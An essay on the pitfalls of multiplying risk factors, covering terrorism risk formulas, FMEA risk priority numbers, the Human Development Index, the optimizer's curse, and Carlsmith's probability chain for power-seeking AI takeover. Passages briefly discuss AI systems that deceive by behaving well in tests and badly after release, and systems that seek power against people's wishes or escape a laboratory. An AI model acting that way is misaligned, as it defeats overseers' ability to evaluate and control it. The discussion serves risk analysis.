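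Past records can also mislead when they combine attackers of different skill. In Brown and Cox's hypothetical data, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11% of the time, so a defender would strengthen the defences against A. But type B worked about twice as well for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks (though the 91% comes from only 11 attacks), while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks. Stronger defences against A would push attackers towards B, where their success rate would roughly double.

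Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge that only the terrorists have. Ezell also complained that they had used toy examples. They replied that one counterexample disproves a general claim. It does, but it doesn't show how often the formula misranks real targets. Their stronger point was that nobody had shown that the formula ranks targets better than chance.

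The National Research Council reached a similar but milder conclusion. Its committee found the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism but kept the three factors as a way of organising information. It wrote that analysts could, in principle, estimate each factor given the others and still multiply, but this would not capture feedback, the effect that a choice about one factor has on the rest. The committee recommended models that predict how adversaries respond, including game theory, rather than fixed probabilities of attack.

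The committee also found that the agency distributing homeland security grants had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. Threat counted for 10% or 20% of the result, and consequence depended mostly on population. The formula therefore came close to distributing money by population, and the agency's staff said recipients found this relatively acceptable.

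### Misuse of AI

People who misuse AI can choose their targets and tools as terrorists do. Suppose that 100 fraudsters a year each want a chatbot to write a scam message, and that 50 try one chatbot and 50 try another. The first refuses 90% of such requests and the second refuses 50%. Multiplying the attempts by the chance that a request gets through gives 5 successes on the strict chatbot and 25 on the lax one. Raising the strict chatbot's refusal rate to 99% seems to prevent 4.5 successes. But once the fraudsters learn which chatbot is lax, all 100 will use it and 50 will succeed, so the improvement to the strict chatbot will prevent nothing.

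The formula still gives the right answer here about which chatbot to fix first. If the lax one started refusing 95% of requests, the fraudsters would switch to the strict one and succeed 10 times. That is more than the 7.5 successes the formula predicts for an even split, but far fewer than 50. Rankings are more likely to be wrong when a developer compares kinds of misuse by the number of attempts in its own logs. A low number may mean that few people want to do something, or that many do but have learned that another company's model is more helpful. In the second case, weakening the safeguard because hardly anyone tests it would bring the attempts back.

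Ordinary accidents are more like floods. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice doesn't target the patients it would hurt most, so likelihood times severity is a reasonable estimate if each patient's risk is about the same. Deceptive AI systems would be a harder case. A system with the goal of gaining influence might behave well in tests and badly after release, which would make test results poor evidence of how it behaves once people rely on it. The best-known attempt to estimate an AI risk by multiplying includes this possibility.

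### A chain of six probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first appeared in 2021) breaks the path to an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures) into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

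| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
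| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is exactly right here, provided that each probability really is conditional on the rows above it. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

There is no covariance term because the conditional probabilities already include the dependence. For example, Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise is fairly high because the earlier premises imply that companies are building dangerous systems and are tempted to use them.

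The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by a fifth raises the result from 5% to 13%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

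Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that people should not estimate probabilities in this way at all. He started from an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each at most a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that the original 2% may have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to assume that after passing four stages, Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the other two.

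A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump had strong support and would pass each of six stages with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that he had weak support and would pass each with 30% probability. His overall chance of passing any one stage was then 36%, and raising that to the sixth power gives 0.2%. His actual chance of passing all six was 5.4%, about 25 times higher, and nearly all of it came from the possibility of strong support. After four wins, strong support would be 90% likely, and his chance of passing the last two stages would be 74%.

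Yudkowsky admits that knowing to use conditional probabilities is not enough. People change their minds less when they imagine four surprising wins than when they see them happen, so even the probabilities they intend as conditional tend to stay too close to their original views.

According to Yudkowsky, two other mistakes push the product down. One is leaving out ways the outcome could happen without one of the listed steps. The other is being reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 26%. Adding more steps can therefore make almost anything look unlikely, including a good outcome. Someone who lists six things that must go right for humanity to keep control of AI, and gives each 80%, will conclude that humanity will probably lose control.

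Carlsmith agrees that the chain leaves out some paths and calls its result a lower bound. For example, a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory without anyone deploying it, or a company might build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit the premises. That total still excludes other AI risks, such as people using AI to seize power. Small additions matter when the main path is unlikely. Five other paths with a 1% chance each would roughly double a 5% estimate.

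Carlsmith replies to the concern about the number of steps that using few premises can hide how many things must happen, and that some outcomes really do require many conditions. The flaws of one method don't show that another is better. A shorter version of the argument has three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and also gives about 5%. This agreement is weak confirmation because, as Carlsmith says, the same person chose these numbers after getting used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

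Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate an egregious example of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that the method is probably good in general. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could condition properly on so many steps. If the early steps went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step. Another comment on the post quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used such chains of conditional probabilities all the time.

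The best evidence on AI comes from a later exercise, described in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the same six premises. Their median estimates were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median estimate for all six being true was 1%, about five times that product.

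That gap fits Yudkowsky's claim, but it could have other causes. The product of several medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. People may also round very small probabilities up when they give a single overall number. On this evidence the two methods can differ by a factor of five, but it isn't clear which is more accurate. The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is larger than the gap between the methods. Most of that disagreement comes from the last three premises, where they gave 25%, 5% and 40% against Carlsmith's 65%, 40% and 95%.

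### Rating factors that depend on each other

The easiest improvement is to state the conditions in the question. For example, raters can be asked to suppose that an AI accident has happened and then say how bad it was, instead of being asked how bad an accident would be. In the two worlds at the start, the accident is ten times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so if it happens, the rater should be 91% sure of being in the dangerous world. The average cost given an accident is therefore €91.8 billion instead of €55 billion, and 0.11 × €91.8 billion gives the correct €10.1 billion. With a long chain, it helps to write down what probably made the earlier steps happen before rating the next one. In Silver's case, that would have meant writing that Trump's support was much stronger than it looked.

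When one unknown affects several factors, scoring each scenario separately is more reliable. Raters choose two or three values of the unknown, such as modest and very capable AI, rate all the factors in each of these scenarios, multiply them, and average the products, weighted by each scenario's probability. Whoever publishes the ranking can also show it for each scenario, so that readers who expect very capable AI can see what they should fund. This method is more work for raters. With two scenarios, the Delphi panel's average expert already had to give more than 80 numbers, and a third would bring that to about 120. Factors can still be correlated within a scenario, but less than across all scenarios.

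Scenarios aren't enough when attackers respond to the defence, because the rater also has to predict the response. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposed a method in which the likelihood of each attack shifts as the defender spends money on security. For AI misuse, this would mean estimating where people will go after a safeguard blocks them and counting the harm they do there.

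Raters can also estimate the product directly. This avoids the covariance problem, but it hides the reasons for the number, and people who forget a necessary step will overestimate. It works best as a check on the multiplied score. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their multiplied result differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. If the gap is large, the rater should look for a step that they didn't condition properly or a path that they left out. If they can't find one, they can still use the size of the gap to judge roughly how far to trust the ranking. On the 80,000 Hours rubric, a fivefold gap equals about 1.4 points, which could change the order of problems that are already close but not of problems that are 4 points apart.

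## Zeros, floors and negative values

If any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 0%, their product is 0%, whatever the other five are. This is zero-sensitivity, where one factor at or near zero pulls the product toward zero.

A score of zero is correct when the harm is impossible. A customer-service chatbot with no access to the payment system can't send money to a fraudster, so the expected loss is zero, however large the loss would be if it could. Adding the likelihood and severity ratings would still give a high total if the severity were high, even though the harm can't happen.

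### Zeros that mean something else

Many events given a probability of zero could still happen. Suppose a form accepts only whole percentages, and a rater thinks an accident that would kill a million people has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. The rater enters 0%, so the expected loss falls from 4,000 deaths a year to zero. The accident then ranks below a fault with a 2% chance each year of killing 50 people, which has an expected loss of one death a year.

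Missing ratings can have the same effect, because a spreadsheet that treats an empty cell as 0 puts the item at the bottom of the list. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by leaving out research areas with too few ratings, but a funder who works down their ranking will still give those areas nothing. The 29 omitted areas include every area the survey listed under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, although the other three areas in that category reached the top 30.

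A rating can also be near zero because the budget in the question is too small. Suppose a programme to secure data centres costs $200 million and would cut the risk of severe harm by 10%, but the first $10 million would pay only for plans and some of the equipment. An expert asked whether $10 million would bring "significant, measurable" progress should strongly disagree, which counts as 1. A $10 million evaluation project that cuts the risk by 0.2% would get a 5. If the experts rate the importance of the security programme at 5 and the evaluation project at 3, the products are 5 and 15. But the full security programme would cut the risk by 0.05% per million dollars, and the evaluation project by only 0.02%.

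The survey's results fit this pattern. Access control, supply chain integrity, the security of model weights and confidential computing (running a model where even the machine's operator can't inspect it) average between 4.50 and 4.75 for importance, about as high as the top ten areas. But their tractability averages are between 2.75 and 3.43, and they rank between 23rd and 44th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording puts areas that need much more money at a disadvantage. Asking separately about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion would distinguish areas that only need more money from areas that would be intractable even with $1 billion.

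### Floors and uneven steps

Rating scales that start at 1 never produce a zero, so they give impossible risks a positive score. With ratings from 1 to 5, an impossible catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a near-certain but trivial harm. A useless but easy research area also scores 5, so it ranks above an area rated 2 for both usefulness and ease, which scores 4.

Raising a factor from the floor of 1 to 2 doubles the product, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 25%. The score is therefore most sensitive to differences between the lowest ratings, where raters may have the least evidence. Few people can say whether a rare event deserves a 1 or a 2 for likelihood, but if its severity is 5, that choice determines whether it scores 5 or 10.

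### The risk priority number

Engineers have dealt with these problems for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which to fix first. The method dates from a 1949 US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means no check would catch it. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

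Only 120 of those 1,000 values can occur. After 1,000, the next highest are 900, 810 and 800. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings therefore share 120 scores, with as many as 24 combinations sharing a single score. Fifteen combinations score 360. One describes a dangerous fault that occurs without warning in about one car in three, though engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production. Another describes an equally common flaw in the car's finish that nobody can catch at the design stage.

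An article in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives a similar pair. Ratings of 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection multiply to 240, and so do ratings of 3, 8 and 10. The first failure can kill a customer if the checks miss a defective part, while the second reaches customers far more often but only annoys them. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) found the same weakness in industrial grids that multiply class numbers, where two scenarios with equal scores can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

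The steps also cause trouble when a team uses the number to measure its progress. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) includes a car industry table that gives an approximate failure rate for each occurrence rating. The table below uses those rates to show the effect of lowering the occurrence rating by one step while severity and detection stay the same.

| Change in occurrence rating | Failure rate before and after | Failures prevented per million parts | Fall in the risk priority number |
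|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 10% to 5% | 50,000 | 10% |
| 7 to 6 | 1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 14% |
| 4 to 3 | 0.01% to 0.001% | 90 | 25% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.001% to 0.0001% | 9 | 33% |

The step that prevents 9 failures brings the largest percentage fall, and the step that prevents 50,000 brings the smallest. Percentage changes in these numbers therefore need careful interpretation, but people still publish them. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of checking a patient's proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. The white paper warns that these figures are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk, and its appendix lists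 the method's flaws, including the multiplication of ordinal ratings.

### Action priority tables

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the German car industry association, the VDA, published a joint handbook that dropped the risk priority number. Instead, a team looks up the three ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. Durivage, in *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, says that a team must act on a high priority, should act on a medium one and could act on a low one. Barsalou adds that, for a high priority, a team may instead justify in writing why its current controls are enough.

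The table separates many failures that the product ties. Barsalou's version gives high priority to the potentially lethal failure that scores 240 and medium priority to the annoying one. The table also treats an occurrence rating of 1 as a true zero. That rating means the failure can't physically happen, so the priority is low even if severity and detection are both 10. The risk priority number for such a failure is 100, and some textbooks recommend action at that level.

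The weight on severity has a drawback, which Quality Digest illustrates with a factory that drilled holes in metal flanges. Workers sometimes misaligned the part, and the article rates this failure 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which makes it a high priority. The factory then spent about $25 on an electrical contact that kept the drill from starting unless the part was in place, and the errors disappeared. The detection rating drops to 2, but the priority remains high. The product falls from 448 to 112, which is also too high for a problem that has gone away. The article notes that workers still have to reposition parts, so improving the jig might be worthwhile, but the remaining problem is lost time, not defective flanges.

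There is little evidence on how well the tables perform. Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of ratings, of which 3,199 had high priority and 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100. A company that acted only on high priorities would therefore have 38% fewer failures to deal with than one that used the threshold of 100, but a company that also acted on medium priorities would have no fewer. In 249 of the high-priority cases, the risk priority number was below 100. The simulation made every rating equally common, which is unlikely on a real list, and it counted the actions required, not the failures prevented.

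*Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) uses real ratings from a Serbian company that sews leather upholstery for cars. Of 27 possible failures, 16 had high or medium priority, too many to fix at once. The table doesn't order failures within a level, so the researchers brought back the risk priority number as one of four criteria, alongside cost-effectiveness, time and disruption to production. Some medium-priority failures had higher risk priority numbers than high-priority ones. Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024) proposed two redesigned tables with the same number of levels for each factor.

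### The Human Development Index

Multiplying also sets an exchange rate between the factors. This is easiest to see when they have familiar units, as in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries by health, education and income. According to the UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, each dimension gets an index between a minimum and a maximum value, so that a country at the minimum scores 0 and one at the maximum scores 1. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of the three. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

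HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In an ordinary average, high income makes up for poor health at the same rate however poor the health is. The geometric mean gives more weight to a gain in the weakest dimension. For a country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, adding 0.1 to the lowest raises the geometric mean by about 0.06, while adding 0.1 to either of the others raises it by about 0.02.

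The change also made the result sensitive to zeros. In 2010 the minimum income was $163 a year per person, the lowest on record, from Zimbabwe in 2008. Zimbabwe's income in the 2010 index was about $176, so its income index, calculated from logarithms, was only 0.012. With a life expectancy of about 47, its health index was 0.43. The value that the index places on one more year of life is the extra income that would raise a country's score by the same amount:

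value of a year = (income index ÷ health index) × income × ln(108,211 ÷ 163) ÷ (83.2 − 20)

Here $108,211 is the maximum income, and 83.2 and 20 are the maximum and minimum life expectancies. For Zimbabwe, everything after the first bracket comes to about $18, which is what a year of life would be worth under an ordinary average with the same limits. The first bracket is 0.028, which reduces the value to about 50 cents.

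Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, published nearly the same figure, $0.51, in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. At that value, a policy that raised average income in Zimbabwe by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would raise the country's score. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the index's value for a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. But the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, according to Ravallion (2012), *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*.

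The floor, or minimum income, caused part of the problem. The UN later lowered it to $100 because people in very poor economies produce a lot that isn't counted in official data, according to a technical note reproduced by BYJU'S (2018). With this floor and the note's slightly different maximums, an income of $176 gives an income index of 0.081 instead of 0.012. That nearly doubles the country's overall score and raises the value of a year of life to about $3.70, although nothing in the country has changed.

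*Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion 2010) reports that Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, argued that it was "incorrect" to calculate these values at all. That reply is weak, because any formula that combines health and income implies a rate at which one makes up for the other. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* offers a better defence. It found that Ravallion's preferred alternative had more sensible trade-offs, but that the official index gave more sensible rankings. A formula can therefore rank most countries reasonably and still be a bad guide to a particular policy.

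The survey's "promise" score also implies exchange rates between importance and tractability. For access control, an extra point of importance adds 2.75 to the product and an extra point of tractability adds 4.75, so one point of tractability is worth 1.7 points of importance. For the top-ranked area, it is worth about 1.2 points. The experts were not asked whether they agreed with these rates.

### Policies that backfire

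A rating scale that starts at 1 can't record that a policy would do harm. Allowing negative ratings creates a different problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Suppose officials rate AI policies from −2 to 2 separately for their effects on accidents and misuse. A policy that makes both much worse scores (−2) × (−2) = 4, the same as one that greatly improves both. A policy that greatly reduces accidents and leaves misuse unchanged scores 0. Adding the ratings instead gives the three policies −4, 4 and 2, which at least ranks them sensibly.

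A positive product of two negative factors can be correct when one factor acts through the other. If extra money would set back a project (negative progress per dollar) and progress on the project would be harmful (negative value of progress), the money does some good. But a funder who sees only the positive score could easily conclude that the project itself is worth supporting.

A policy might either help or backfire. Suppose a new rule for reporting AI incidents has a 60% chance of preventing 100 deaths and a 40% chance of driving companies to hide faults, which would cause 200 deaths. Multiplying the chance of success by its benefit gives 60 deaths prevented, but this leaves out the possible harm. Including it gives 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so on average the rule would cause 20 more deaths than it prevents.

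The top-ranked area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, raises this problem. One respondent worried that such research could offset its safety benefits by also advancing dual-use capabilities, those with harmful as well as useful applications. On the survey's scale, "strongly disagree" covers both research that wouldn't reduce the risk and research that would increase it. If an area does more harm than good, higher tractability makes it worse to fund but still raises its score when the ratings are multiplied. A separate question about possible harm would let the team take such areas out of the ranking and examine them individually.

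### Comparing the repairs

The table applies four methods to failures from this section. The third failure is the impossible one, with severity and detection both 10, and the fourth is the drilling fault after the factory fitted the contact.

| Failure (severity, occurrence, detection) | Product | Sum | Place if severity decides first | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill, checks catch most cases (10, 8, 3) | 240 | 21 | 1st | High |
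| Minor annoyance, checks miss it (3, 8, 10) | 240 | 21 | 4th | Medium |
| Would kill, but can't happen (10, 1, 10) | 100 | 21 | 2nd | Low |
| Drilling fault that no longer causes defects (7, 8, 2) | 112 | 17 | 3rd | High |

Adding works poorly here because a zero on one factor doesn't make the total zero, so the impossible failure ties with the one that can kill. Adding does work on logarithmic scales, but they can't represent a true zero, so people replace it with a floor. On the 80,000 Hours rubric, the lowest solvability score stands for solving 0.01% of the problem. An unsolvable problem could therefore score 16 points for scale and 12 for neglectedness, for a total of 28. Raters need to remove unsolvable problems before adding the scores.

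Wheeler suggests ranking by severity first. Raters score each factor from 1 to 5 and write the scores as a three-digit code starting with severity, so 5-1-1 comes before 4-5-5. This avoids multiplying ordinal ratings and gives each of the 125 combinations its own code. But a reader objected that on a longer scale, 811 would come before 799. A failure of severity 8 that almost never happens and that checks always catch would then outrank one of severity 7 that happens constantly and is nearly impossible to detect.

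An override is a milder option. The old car industry rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. Another reader of Wheeler's article sorts failures into severity classes (9 to 10, 4 to 8 and 1 to 3) and uses the product only within each class. An override keeps minor risks from outranking the most severe ones, which is also the purpose of the thresholds that AI developers use. It works only if few items qualify, and it gives raters a reason to move a severity rating up or down by a point.

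The most complete repair is to replace ratings with real quantities, so that a zero means a true zero. Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, proposes multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability and dividing the result by 11 minus the detection rating. The impossible failure then scores 0. But detection is still a rating, and even a perfect check (a rating of 1) leaves a tenth of the original cost. Multiplying instead by the estimated share of failures that the check misses would remove that floor, and the drilling fault in the table would also score 0.

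Cut-offs set a minimum for each factor, so a high rating on one can't make up for a low rating on the other. O'Brien and colleagues say they listed only areas that averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 listed areas fall short on tractability. Safety in interactions between several AI agents averages 3.86, and research on the limits of language models' reasoning averages 3.50. The list also omits two areas that pass, communication protocols between agents (ranked 16th) and pluralistic value alignment (ranked 19th), which aims to make AI respect differing human values. The published list is the top 15 areas by the product of the two ratings, and the stated rule would also have produced 15 areas.

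The difference matters most to people whose field is on only one of the two lists. Work on language models' reasoning has a perfect 5.00 for importance, which makes up for its lower tractability score in the product. Pluralistic value alignment averages exactly 4 on both questions, so it only just passes the rule. Six of the 15 areas that pass have an average of exactly 4 on at least one question, and each would have failed if one respondent had given it a point less on that question.

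## Uncertainty and how many digits a score deserves

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second with a score of 20.22, and tests for deception, scheming and persuasion ranked third with 20.19. Three experts rated the second-ranked area and four rated the third, so the gap of 0.03 is almost certainly noise.

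The weapons area's average importance of 4.67 came from three people, two of whom answered 5 and one 4. It would have scored 18.78 and come fifth if one of the 5s had been a 4, or scored 21.67 and come first if the 4 had been a 5. A single answer matters less when more people answer. Monitoring of AI agents had nine raters, and if one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have fallen from 19.70 to 19.23 and it would have stayed in fourth place.

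O'Brien and colleagues published variances, which measure how far answers spread around their average, for only 15 areas: the five on which experts agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. None of the top three areas is among the 15. Monitoring of AI agents is one of the five with the most agreement, with variances of 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. If its nine raters are a random sample of experts, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 17 to 22.5. The 16 highest-ranked areas all score within that interval.

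For research on verifiable and robust AI architectures, the variances were 2.63 and 2.97. Answers spread evenly over all five options would have a variance of about 2, so the 12 raters were close to splitting into two opposing groups. The area's score of 13.06 ranks it 45th, but its interval runs from about 8 to 18, which includes the scores of every area ranked 11th to 71st. Its average suggests that the area is moderately promising, though few of the raters may have thought so.

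All five areas with the strongest agreement are in the top 15, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of strong promise. The overlap is partly due to high averages limiting how much answers can vary. Nine answers that average 4.67 can't have a variance above 1, because most of them must be 5s, while nine answers that average 3 can have a variance of 4. The team describes its results as "directional" and asks readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

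### How errors multiply

More raters would narrow these intervals, but the errors in a product are often much larger when the factors are real quantities. Suppose that someone estimates three independent factors, and for each one is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 10 of the estimate, in either direction. The worst case is an error of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, but all three errors would have to be large and point the same way. If each factor has a lognormal distribution, the 90% interval for the product extends a factor of

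10^√3 ≈ 54

in either direction. If the errors tend to move together, it is wider.

The uncertainty also separates the median of the product from its mean. A factor can be ten times too low or ten times too high, but on a scale of euros or deaths the second error is much bigger than the first. The mean is therefore higher than the median. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has standard deviation σ,

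mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The table applies this to a product of three factors.

| 90% interval for each factor | 90% interval for the product | Mean of the product ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 6.7 | 2 |
| Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 54 | 19 |
| Within a factor of 20 | Within a factor of 179 | 145 |

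Multiplying three best guesses, each in the middle of its range, gives the median loss, but the expected loss is the mean. If each guess is uncertain by a factor of 10, a risk whose best guesses multiply to €1 million a year has an expected loss of €19 million a year, so it should rank above a well-understood risk of €5 million a year.

This correction is large and sensitive to the width of the intervals. In the €19 million example, about 78% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible values, and the true value has an 89% chance of being below the mean. A rater who widened each interval from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20, without changing any best guess, would raise the mean almost eightfold. People usually think less carefully about an interval's width than about its centre. If one of the factors is a probability, it can't exceed 100%, which cuts off part of the upper tail and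 lowers the mean.

These figures give some support to the 4-point gap that 80,000 Hours required for confidence. An error of a factor of 54 is about 3.5 points on its scale. If two problems have independent errors of that size, a 4-point lead gives a 91% chance that the leading problem is really better, and a 1-point lead gives a 63% chance.

### When a single number misleads

The Fermi paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars should contain many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from entering a single number for each factor.

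"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example that multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you enter the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance of intelligent life at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 inhabited stars on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

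The average number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of an empty galaxy differs because all the stars share the same nine unknown factors. If a few of those factors are tiny, life is rare everywhere.

For the Drake equation itself, 64% of the published estimates gave more than 100 civilisations in the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues replaced each factor with a distribution and found a mean of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. The result depends on how uncertain people are about the origin of life. Their standard deviation for the rate at which life begins is 50 orders of magnitude, which may seem too large, but raising the centre of that distribution by 10 orders of magnitude made little difference. A second method, which drew each factor at random from published estimates, still gave a 30% chance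 that the expected number is below one.

This second method also works on chains of probabilities about AI. In one survey, 42 readers of the websites Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum gave a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The analyst drew one answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The mean was 9.6%, but the analyst's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low products.

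Commenters objected to the choice of average. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2%, but an insurer that covered many separate risks of this kind would see about 15% of them happen and would go bankrupt if it set premiums for 2%. The analyst replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, and that funders should try to find out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk, for example by studying whether people could contain a system that seeks power.

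The objection seems right, given what a score is for. The Fermi calculation estimates the chance that 100 billion stars, which share the same uncertain factors, are all empty, and that chance depends on the spread of the estimates. An AI takeover is a single event, so its probability is just the mean of the estimates. The mean is the likelihood to use in an expected loss, while the spread is a reason to pay for research before committing to an expensive policy.

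Another objection was that drawing each step from a different person ignores how one person's answers are related. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps 90% and another gives each 20%. Their totals are 53% and 0.006%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of 2.8%, because nearly every mixture includes some of the low answers. When the analyst instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the headline average from 1.6% to 2.3%. The analyst considered this tolerable given uncertainty of a factor of ten or more, but it nearly doubles the mean, which is the number that belongs in an expected loss.

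### The optimizer's curse

Even if every score on a list is right on average, the top score is probably too high. Items reach the top partly because their true values are high and partly because their errors happened to raise their scores. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Among 76 worthless projects, it would be about 2.4. Real differences between the projects reduce this overestimate, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the project with the highest estimate is worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average, rather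 than the 0.22 originally reported, and 27% of the time it is not the best project.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision, but it is a mistake to expect that option to be as good as its estimate. This holds when all the estimates are equally reliable. When some are much noisier than others, choosing the highest also leads to worse decisions.

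In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 imaginary charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. The two groups were equally good on average. A donor who chose the highest estimate picked a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

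Smith and Winkler's correction moves each estimate towards a prior, which is what someone would have guessed before doing the analysis:

adjusted score = w × score + (1 − w) × prior

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

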